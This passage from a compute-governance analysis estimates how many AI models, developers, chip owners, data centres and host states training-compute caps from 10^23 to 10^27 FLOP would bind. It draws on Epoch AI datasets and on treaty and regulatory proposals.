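The first model that Epoch AI estimated above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26. The only other model above that level on the mid-2025 list is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI inferred that figure from the likely size of Anthropic's earlier models and thinks the true value was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so Opus 4 may be above or below 10^26. For speculative entries in general, Epoch AI gives a far wider error band, a factor of 31 in either direction.

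OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The 10^26 level is 1.6 times that, a gap smaller than the method's average error. A cap of 10^26 in mid-2025 would almost certainly have bound xAI, and possibly Anthropic and OpenAI, all of which are American.

As of July 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's public data was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. The record had stood for a surprisingly long time, given that the largest runs had been growing several-fold each year. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not judged much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. The big companies were using much of their computing power to look for efficient training methods before committing to another long run.

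So a newer and better model need not come from a larger training run, and Grok 4's record may be real. But Grok 4 might also appear to hold the record only because developers have not disclosed the training compute of their latest models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI forecast around 30 by the start of 2027. This section identifies only Grok-3, Grok 4 and possibly Claude Opus 4.

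No developer is publicly known to have trained a model above 10^27. Grok 4 used half that much compute, and a company that hasn't published its compute could have crossed the line. The count also depends on whether fine-tuning is included. Epoch AI records it separately from a model's main training total, whereas Aguirre's cap would include it.

| Cap | Known models above it | Developers | Home countries |
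|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | at least 324 in May 2025, about 420 with later finds | roughly 100 or more | at least 18 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 50 to 100 in mid-2025, probably near the top | at least 15, perhaps 20 to 35 | at least 4 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 in mid-2025, up to 55 | 12, of which 7 by a wide margin | 4 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 or 3 by July 2026, perhaps more | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| 10^27 FLOP | none by July 2026 | none known | none known |

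### Why the law would count differently

Several laws and proposals already use these levels. The EU treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose and 10^25 as a sign of systemic risk. By Epoch AI's count, hundreds of models are above the lower level and 33 are above the higher one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other proposed thresholds, including 10^23 from Bilge, 10^24 from Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI.

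The usual threshold in the United States is 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on models above it until President Trump revoked the order. California's legislature used the same threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. SB 53 uses it too, as a reader of MIRI's post on thresholds points out. Based on public evidence, a 10^26 threshold would have applied to one to three companies in mid-2025.

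A regulator's list would still differ from a researcher's, partly because they count different compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, including synthetic data and fine-tuning. Qwen-2.5 72B would need only 27% more than its estimated 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to cross the EU's higher threshold. That increase is plausible, since synthetic data alone added about that much in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. If the same were true of Qwen, Alibaba would join the twelve developers without training a new model.

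Counts also differ in how they treat versions of the same model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, and it leaves out the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B made by others. SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that did this to another firm's model would have become subject to the law even if it had never pre-trained a model of its own.

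The EU's rules apply to models that a provider offers on the EU market, wherever it trained them. A Chinese developer that sells only at home could therefore be above 10^25 FLOP and have no duties under those rules. An international training cap, by contrast, would apply to the developer's training run even if no one outside the company ever used the model.

Under these rules, OpenAI can appear as eight models in Epoch AI's list, one developer in the table, and one provider under EU law. A joint project between two firms might count as one model but two developers to stop. A negotiator who wants to know how many parties a cap affects should start by counting developers and then check which of them still train at that scale, because the number of models mostly reflects how productive the largest companies are.

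The tally also leaves out companies that have enough chips for a run of this size but have not done one. Microsoft was on Epoch AI's list of companies to check but has no model among the 33.

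## Counting the firms that own or rent enough chips

A count of actors capable of training a model above 10^25 FLOP has to cover both the owners of AI chips and the firms that use them. Microsoft has no known model above that level, but it owns enough chips for hundreds of runs that size. OpenAI has more models above that level than any other developer and owns almost none of the chips it uses. Many chips count toward both an owner and a user, because their owners rent them out.

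### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Running them all would take over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025.

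Not all of those chips were running, because owners need weeks or months to install them after delivery. About 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if the lag is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the sales totals cover five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and do not exclude retired chips. Most of the underlying estimates have 90% intervals that span about a factor of two.

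Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its newsletter puts their share at "about two-thirds", so the estimate could be off by several points. Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta has about 2.3 million, which leaves roughly 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together.

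These figures are indirect because companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among the customers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Most of these estimates date from 2024 or early 2025, and few analysts have covered Oracle. Google's and Amazon's own chips are simpler to allocate because Epoch AI assigns them to the company that designed them.

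The other 29% comes to about 5.8 million H100e. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world total, or about a million, not counting smuggled chips and any computing they rent abroad. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, had about 550,000. Nobody has a good public breakdown of the remaining 4 million or so. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds are probably the most important group. The largest is CoreWeave, which likely owned more than xAI did at the end of 2025, and there are dozens of others. Other owners include companies that run their own AI systems, research bodies such as the US national laboratories, and government-backed "sovereign AI" projects. Sovereign AI made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies appear to own most of those projects.

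*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. A government without its own machine can still rent one, so a list of state-owned supercomputers would miss some states that could train above a cap.

### Who uses them

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimated how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025. The figures cover research, training and inference.

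| Developer | Median, in H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's total chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo that gives Anthropic 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's total chips and a guess at the lab's share |
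| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements and satellite images |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported. Epoch AI divided the power of the data centres OpenAI uses by the power each type of chip needs, assuming OpenAI acquired Nvidia chips in the same mix as Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it converted OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 into chips at market prices and got 1.64 million chips, within 6% of the main estimate.

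The estimate of Anthropic's capacity depends on a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its own investors. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests this may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips. Scaling by spending instead would give Anthropic about 730,000 H100e, below the bottom of the estimate's interval.

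The estimate for Google DeepMind starts with about 5 million H100e owned by Google. Epoch AI assumes 69% of them were running and that DeepMind had 46% of those, but the lab's share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. The estimate for Meta has the same weakness, because Meta also uses its chips to recommend posts and advertisements and doesn't say how it divides them.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval. Epoch AI's documentation gives the company's median as 635,000 instead of 615,000, but the difference is too small to affect which caps it could exceed.

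The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% to 51% of the chips then in operation. All five developers may have far more by now. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 total.

### The largest run each developer could manage

To turn a fleet into a maximum training run, a drafter multiplies three numbers:

largest feasible run = chips × share given to one run × output per chip over 90 days

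In the efficient case, an H100 performs 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. If OpenAI used 30% of its 1.74 million H100e (about 523,000) for one 90-day run, the run would total 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP. If it used 10%, the total would be 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Developer | Run at 30% of fleet | Run at 10% of fleet | Share needed for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.1 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 3.7 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 8% |
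| Anthropic | 2.8 × 10^27 | 9.3 × 10^26 | 11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.3 × 10^27 | 7.7 × 10^26 | 13% |
| SpaceXAI | 1.4 × 10^27 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 21% |

All five could exceed a cap of 10^27 at a 30% share, but only OpenAI and Google DeepMind could at 10%. The 30% result holds even if every fleet is at the bottom of its interval. The 10% result is much less stable, because none of the five could exceed the cap if every fleet were at the bottom of its interval, and four could if every fleet were at the top.

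Real runs tend to get about a third of the efficient output, which has the same effect as cutting the share of chips used from 30% to 10%. At 30% of the fleet and realistic output, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind pass 10^27. SpaceXAI would need 63% of its chips for a run that size, and OpenAI would need 22%. All five could exceed a cap of 10^26 with a tenth of their chips, even at the lower output.

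More than five firms are capable of a training run at 10^27. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave each own enough chips for one, at least on paper. But the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI uses belong mostly to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so adding users to owners counts the same hardware twice. If a cloud company ended OpenAI's lease, it could use the chips for its own run, and OpenAI might no longer have enough.

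### What share of a fleet one run takes

GPT-4.5 is the best-documented case of a developer giving a large share of its chips to one run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If its fleet grew at a steady rate, it had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, so the run used between 20% and 50% of the fleet.

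These numbers fit badly with the usual estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Even with the fewest chips and the shortest duration, each chip would have averaged only about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a fifth of the efficient rate. Either the run used its chips inefficiently or one of the estimates is wrong.

Meta used a smaller share of its chips for Llama 4 Behemoth, training it on 32,000 H100s, or about 13% of the roughly 248,000 H100 equivalents its AI lab had at the end of 2024.

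Company accounts give lower figures because they average over a year. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. Those runs made up 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

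OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024 in addition to $5 billion on research, so final runs took about 7% of its total computing budget for the year. The share could have been much larger while a run was under way. If one four-month run had accounted for all the spending on final runs, it would have used about a fifth of the computing OpenAI bought in those months.

Denain and Wu point out that spending also understates the share of FLOP that goes to final runs, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. But a developer with many paying customers would still find it hard to sustain a share of 30%. OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and inference in 2025, so a run using 30% of its chips would have taken about 60% of those available for research.

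Training runs have also grown more slowly than chip fleets in recent years, according to Epoch AI. It is therefore reasonable to guess that an ordinary large run today uses around 10% of its developer's fleet. For a treaty drafter who wants to know what a developer could do if it tried, 30% or more is a better figure, since OpenAI has probably come close to that before.

The low share of AI computing that goes to training released models may also help to explain why so few models above 10^26 FLOP have appeared. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast far more, but it assumed that this share would be 40% in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's share in 2024 was about 7%.

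### An upper bound for the rest of the market

The five largest owners hold 71% of the world's chips, so treaty negotiators who knew exactly what those five were doing would still have to account for the other 29%. On the January estimate of 15 million H100e worldwide, that is 4.35 million H100e. An efficient 90-day run needs about 1,290 H100e for 10^25 FLOP and 129,000 for 10^27, so these chips could support at most about 3,400 runs at once at the lower level or 34 at the higher one.

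| World stock | Outside the five largest owners | Runs at 10^25 | Runs at 10^26 | Runs at 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million (January estimate) | 4.35 million | 3,400 | 340 | 34 |
| 20 million (sold by end of 2025) | 5.8 million | 4,500 | 450 | 45 |
| 16 million (running, three-month lag) | 4.6 million | 3,600 | 360 | 36 |
| 12 million (running, six-month lag) | 3.5 million | 2,700 | 270 | 27 |

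The choice of stock figure matters less than the assumptions about the runs. If chips deliver a third of the efficient output, the first row falls to about 1,100 runs at 10^25 and 11 at 10^27. The bound counts only simultaneous runs, but chips can be reused after a 90-day run, so the same hardware could support about four times as many runs over a year.

The number of firms that could really do this is much smaller, for three reasons.

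The chips are scattered, and a training run needs its chips to exchange results constantly. A thousand chips spread over fifty offices can't do that with ordinary methods. A national laboratory's supercomputer may be well networked, but a company that bought a few servers for its own data could not use them for a run of 10^25 operations. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warns that this limit may weaken, because developers are learning to train one model across chips in different places.

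The chips in the remainder are often already in use. CoreWeave's chips count towards it, but two customers accounted for 65% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026, and Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. Another firm could train on those chips only if it displaced those customers. SpaceX's chips are also in the remainder, but SpaceXAI is already on the list of five developers.

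Some of these chips are slow or specialised in practice. A chip with weak memory or slow links can match an H100's rated speed and still perform badly in a large training run. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China by rated speed, but Epoch AI cautions that real performance may differ.

Nobody knows how large the combined discount should be. If only one in ten of the chips not held by the largest owners were free and well connected, those chips could support 340 efficient runs at 10^25 but only three at 10^27. At the realistic output, they could support about 110 runs at 10^25 and one at 10^27. So even on pessimistic assumptions, more than a hundred runs at 10^25 are probably possible without the largest owners' chips, but almost none may be possible at 10^27.

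*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds that in past years, leaving out one outlier, the largest model used between about 10% and 50% of all the computing that went into that year's notable models. If the share is 50%, at most two developers can train at that scale. In their forecast, Kumar and Manning allowed the share to fall as low as 5%, which would leave room for twenty. These figures are relative to the largest model of a given year, so they don't show how many developers a fixed cap would bind, but they suggest that the number of firms able to match the largest run has usually been small.

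### Renting a run

The upper bound assumes that only the owners of chips can use them, but a firm with no chips can rent enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. This would cost about $8 million if the firm uses them very efficiently, or a little over $20 million at typical efficiency. Thousands of companies could afford that.

The AI developer MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, rents all of its research computing, according to its filings. It spent $141 million on that computing in the year to September 2025, or about $35 million a quarter. At the October 2026 index price for H100s, $35 million rents enough chip-hours for 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the efficient case and 1.5 × 10^25 in the realistic one. MiniMax had no model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of those above 10^25 FLOP, so a cap at that level would not have bound it then. It would have exceeded that level if it had put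 one quarter's research budget into a single run.

Developers can also rent enough chips for larger runs. SpaceX has agreed to rent Google 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October 2026. It has a smaller deal, for $150 million a month, with the start-up Reflection AI. If Reflection pays the same rate as Google, it gets about 46,000 H100e, enough for 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at full efficiency or about 1.2 × 10^26 at typical efficiency. Reflection could then train a model above 10^26 FLOP, even though it was not on any list of large chip owners.

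Scarce supply still limits what renters can do, and the biggest customers reserve chips years ahead. A new customer is much more likely to find 1,300 chips than 129,000, so renting adds many more actors able to train a model at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^27.

Renting chips also puts the cloud provider in a position to see what the developer is doing. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, three companies hold 63% of the world's cloud infrastructure. Developers of frontier models are far less concentrated. The paper puts their Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, at about 490 in 2025. A monopoly would score 10,000, and twenty developers of equal size would score 500.

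*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) builds on that difference by proposing a Secure Chips Agreement, under which member states would not let their most advanced chips be used for excessively risky training runs. The plan begins with a unique digital identity for each of these chips and a registry to track them. States would also share limited information about cloud computing jobs, and cloud providers would help manage the risk because they host the runs.

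### Which count should a treaty use?

A treaty could be designed around the developers that already train above the cap or around everyone who could. People who favour covering only current developers mostly worry about how many firms regulators can handle. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring developers to get approval for frontier models, responds to the objection that the number of regulated firms could be "so large as to defy manageability." It argues that a high compute threshold keeps the number low, so regulators have fewer sites to inspect and can review each project faster. It expects the cost of training a frontier model, perhaps $1 billion by 2027, to keep most firms out.

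That reply works for a cap near the frontier but not for a cap of 10^25, which a firm can reach for about the price of a large office building. Hyperdimensional opposes compute thresholds partly because, as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more of the industry, including start-ups that regulators never meant to burden.

In a related proposal, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. This would give regulators a short list of firms, but the list could leave out important developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to DeepSeek, a small company that built a highly influential model and that a threshold based on developer size might have missed. The report also warns that a size threshold can catch a huge company in another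 industry that is only experimenting with AI.

The argument for counting every firm with access to enough chips is that if a treaty covers only the developers that already train above 10^25 FLOP, another firm can rent chips and take their place. Each government also has to believe that its rivals are complying, and it can't learn that from a list of companies that have announced their models. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that, to keep the option of restraining AI development, governments would need a regime based on Scher and colleagues' proposal. All AI clusters above a certain size would move into monitored data centres, and authorities would track chip production so that new chips went only to those centres. The paper also proposes restricting research on distributed training, which could make scattered chips useful for a banned run.

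Scher and colleagues would have inspectors first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. They would have to check this for every large owner, including firms that have never trained a model. The drawback is that a bank or a hospital would have to answer to inspectors because of what its hardware could do.

The objection about manageability is strongest against a count of the firms that could rent enough chips. At 10^25 FLOP, nobody could list every firm with $8 million to spend, and the list would be out of date as soon as prices fell. But enforcing a treaty doesn't require that list if inspectors can monitor the chips' owners, because renters can't train without the owners' hardware. Five companies would account for about 71% of that hardware, and much of the difficulty would be in tracking the 4 million or so H100e that Epoch AI can't attribute to a named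 owner. Counting the developers currently bound is still useful for a separate purpose, identifying who would lose something on the day the ban took effect and is therefore likely to fight it.

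## Counting the data centres and the states that host them

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI chips and spreads them over many buildings. An inspectorate therefore can't work out from a count of owners how many sites it has to watch or which governments have to let it in. No official world list of AI data centres exists, but independent researchers have built partial ones, often estimating a site's size from clues such as the number of fans on its roof.

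### How researchers find and measure a site

Epoch AI maintains the main public list of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, staff first hear of most sites through company announcements, news stories, social media posts or other databases. They also find some by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites they noticed while looking for part of a nearby Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of cleared land on satellite images, with buildings that matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

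On satellite images, outdoor or rooftop cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Permits add details that images can't show. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may name the owner and the number of planned buildings. *American Data Centers* (marksblogg, 2025) reports that Business Insider collected generator permits from every US state and identified 1,240 sites. These include data centres of all kinds, and most may hold few AI chips or none.

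When nobody has disclosed the number of chips, Epoch AI works it out from the cooling:

1. Count the cooling units, measure their fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove.
2. Divide by an overhead factor to get the IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computing hardware.
3. Infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier.
4. Divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server around it.

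Epoch AI estimated the power of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, from its seven cooling towers and got 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit implied. Estimating power from cooling equipment can also fail. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. Overall, Epoch AI reckons that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

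Step 3 adds another error, because power is a poor guide to computing capacity unless the chip is known. The table compares four sites using Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its site estimates, and Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's site data. The last column scales each site to the 129,000 H100e that an efficient 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs.

| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100e | Power needed for 129,000 H100e |
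|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Lake Mariner, United States | Google TPU v7 | 210 MW | 293,000 | 92 MW |
| Meta Los Lunas, United States | Nvidia B300 | 118 MW | 134,000 | 114 MW |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 271 MW |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 684 MW |

An inspector who assumed Google's chips at Zhangbei would overestimate its capacity by a factor of more than seven.

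### The old dataset and its replacement

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled the first large public dataset of AI supercomputers, with about 500 systems, for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They ran automated Google searches for terms such as "GPU cluster", added published supercomputer rankings, and looked up each system by hand. They estimated that the dataset covered 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025.

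Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) puts the dataset's coverage at 43% of Meta's capacity and 20% of Microsoft's, but less than 4% of Google's own chips. The total of 500 counts some sites more than once, because the compilers created a new record whenever an owner increased a cluster's performance by more than 20%. They also removed the names of Chinese systems and rounded their figures to one significant digit, partly to keep owners from taking the underlying information offline.

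Epoch AI has since deprecated that dataset and points readers to its AI Data Centers database, launched in November 2025. The replacement has far fewer entries but covers much more of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates its share at 45% in early November 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 78%.

The two datasets also have different minimum sizes. For systems built after 2024, the old one required the equivalent of at least 1,000 H100s. The new one includes sites that will draw roughly 100 MW once complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). With current Nvidia chips, 100 MW supports about 114,000 H100 equivalents.

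### How many sites are large enough

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists 86 sites for mid-September. Some of the 99 were still under construction, because Epoch AI adds a site once building has started and it expects the project to be finished.

In Globaia's copy of the data, the sites totalled 13.9 million H100e and 13.3 GW in early September. At the same ratio, 15.7 GW would support about 16.5 million H100e.

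Almost every listed site is big enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes 12,900 H100e in the efficient case. The smallest in the September data appears to be an xAI cluster in Atlanta with 11,470 H100e, which would need 101 days. The next smallest, Zhangbei, has nearly 32,000. These figures assume that one run uses the whole site, which is generous because most large data centres run several jobs at once.

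The count at 10^27 is harder because Epoch AI's published summaries give H100e figures for only some sites. Ten of them have estimates above 129,000:

- Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,475,000)
- OpenAI Stargate Abilene (1,019,000)
- Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle (818,000)
- Meta Prometheus (770,000)
- Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta (769,000)
- Google Pryor (637,000)
- Anthropic Lake Mariner (293,000)
- Colossus 1 (at least 200,000)
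- Meta Aiken (147,000)
- Meta Los Lunas (134,000)

A normal error in the power estimate could put the last two below the threshold. Four more sites almost certainly qualify on power alone, bringing the total to 14. *Map & projects*, another copy of Epoch AI's data from mid-2026, lists Microsoft's Wisconsin site, Google Columbus, an Amazon site in Madison and DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, all at 240 MW or more.

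The full number of sites above 129,000 H100e is probably about twice as high, and I estimate it at 25 to 35. If sizes fall along a straight line on a logarithmic chart, from Google Pryor in sixth place down to Zhangbei near the bottom of the list, about 27 sites would be above that size. The sizes on that line would add up to around 15 million H100e for the whole list, reasonably close to the 16.5 million derived from power.

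At 45% coverage, Epoch AI's data leave out about 20 million H100e. To correct the counts for the missing sites, a drafter has to guess how large those sites are. If the missing computing power is spread over sites in the same way as the known part, each count should be divided by the coverage. The highest possible count would come from assuming that every missing chip is in a site just big enough for the training run in question.

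| 90-day run | H100e needed | Sites in Epoch AI's database | Corrected, same mix of sizes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,290 | up to 99 | 130 to 330 | about 15,600 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12,900 | up to 98 | 130 to 330 | about 1,650 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 129,000 | 14 by name, probably 25 to 35 | 35 to 90 | about 180 |

For 10^27, the true number is probably nearer the uncorrected count. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI is confident that the database captures most of the sites that have held or will hold the size record through 2028, and a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to keep out of the news. But sites somewhat above 129,000 H100e are easier to miss than record-holders, so I wouldn't rule out 50.

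The corrected figure for 10^25 is surely too low. A site of 1,290 H100e draws between one and two megawatts, around a hundredth of what Epoch AI usually requires for inclusion, so its database barely covers sites of that size.

All these figures are for the efficient case. At realistic output, only the first six sites on the list have published estimates high enough to reach 10^27, and DayOne Nusajaya may be a seventh.

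The estimates also change quickly. The mid-2026 copy listed QTS Richmond as the second-largest site in the world, at 658 MW. By November it was no longer in the top five, even though the fifth-largest site was below 658 MW, so Epoch AI must have lowered its estimate for QTS Richmond or removed it. The estimate for Colossus 2 rose by a third in the last days of November.

### Clusters of tens or hundreds of chips

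Nobody has published a count of clusters with tens or hundreds of AI chips. Both of Epoch AI's datasets exclude them by design, and I know of no government register that lists them. The only evidence is individual examples, mostly from organisations that publicise their machines.

State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* lists Nvidia clusters of every size, with coverage up to October 2026. About 30 of the clusters that seem to be running have between 1,290 and 12,900 H100 equivalents (H100e), enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP but not 10^26. Hardly any of these would be large enough for Epoch AI's newer database, so the number of known sites that can reach 10^25 FLOP is closer to 130 than 99.

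| Cluster | Host | Chips | H100e | 90-day run, efficient case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, national supercomputer | Germany | 23,536 GH200 | 23,500 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Jane Street, trading firm | United States | 4,032 GB300 | 10,200 | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Isambard-AI, national supercomputer | United Kingdom | 5,448 GH200 | 5,400 | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Eli Lilly, drug company | United States | 1,016 B300 | 2,600 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
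| Gefion, foundation-owned | Denmark | 1,528 H100 | 1,500 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| ASPIRE 2A+, national supercomputer | Singapore | 320 H100 | 320 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Berzelius, university | Sweden | 752 A100 | 240 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Gadi, national supercomputer | Australia | 16 A100 | 5 | 3.9 × 10^22 |

Public research centres are over-represented here because they publish exact chip counts, while most companies don't. For each drug company that announces a new machine, several others may have one they haven't announced. The University of Cape Town is building a shared AI facility for African researchers but hasn't said how many chips it will hold.

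A cluster of about a thousand chips is large enough to exceed a low cap. The South Korean company SK Telecom trained its A.X K1 model on 1,024 to 1,536 H200s in about 73 days, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a survey of national AI projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The model uses 33 billion parameters for each token, and its training text contained about 10 trillion tokens. If the company went through that text once, the rule of thumb gives 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft. A site of that size would draw perhaps two or three megawatts.

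Chip sales give a rough idea of how many small clusters there could be. If a tenth of the roughly 4 million H100e without a known owner were in clusters of 130, there would be about 3,100 clusters, each able to reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The tenth is a guess, and the number of clusters changes in proportion to it.

### What a tenfold lower cap does to the count

Without data on small clusters, the best available approach is to assume a pattern and see what follows. Many things that vary enormously in size, such as cities, roughly follow a power law, in which the number of items above a given size falls as a power of that size:

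number of sites above size s = number above a reference size × (reference size ÷ s)^a

The exponent a describes how much small sites outnumber large ones. Breaking a cap ten times lower takes a tenth of the chips over the same 90 days, so the number of sites able to break it rises by a factor of 10^a. That factor is about 5 if a is 0.7 and 10 if a is 1.

The table below is an illustration, not an estimate. It starts from 30 sites at 10^27, within the range given above, and applies both exponents.

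| Cap | H100e needed | Sites if a = 0.7 | Sites if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 129,000 | 30 | 30 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12,900 | 150 | 300 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,290 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 130 | 3,800 | 30,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 13 | 19,000 | 300,000 |

Epoch AI's coverage figure implies a world stock of roughly 37 million H100e in November 2026, which provides a check on these numbers. With an exponent of 1, sites between 129,000 and 1.3 million H100e hold about 9 million in total, and so does every tenfold band below them. Five such bands would hold about 45 million, more than the implied world stock. So the right-hand column can't be correct all the way down, and its figure for 10^23 is the least believable in the table.

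With an exponent of 0.7, each band holds about half as much compute as the one above it, and the five together hold only 17 or 18 million H100e, which leaves half of the world's stock unaccounted for. Either small sites are more common than the middle column shows, or the top band has closer to 60 sites than 30.

A line fitted to the known sites in Epoch AI's own list has an exponent of about 0.9, but the list leaves out most sites under 100 MW, which makes the line look flatter than it is at that end. My guess is that the exponent is about 1 among large sites and lower among small ones. If so, each tenfold cut in the cap would multiply the number of sites by five to ten, compared with three to four for the number of models above the cap.

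Allowing runs longer than 90 days would bring in smaller sites at every level.

### Which states host the chips

The most quoted national shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which found that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15%. CNAS writes that the two countries have 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI, but its footnote leads back to the same dataset, so its figure isn't independent confirmation.

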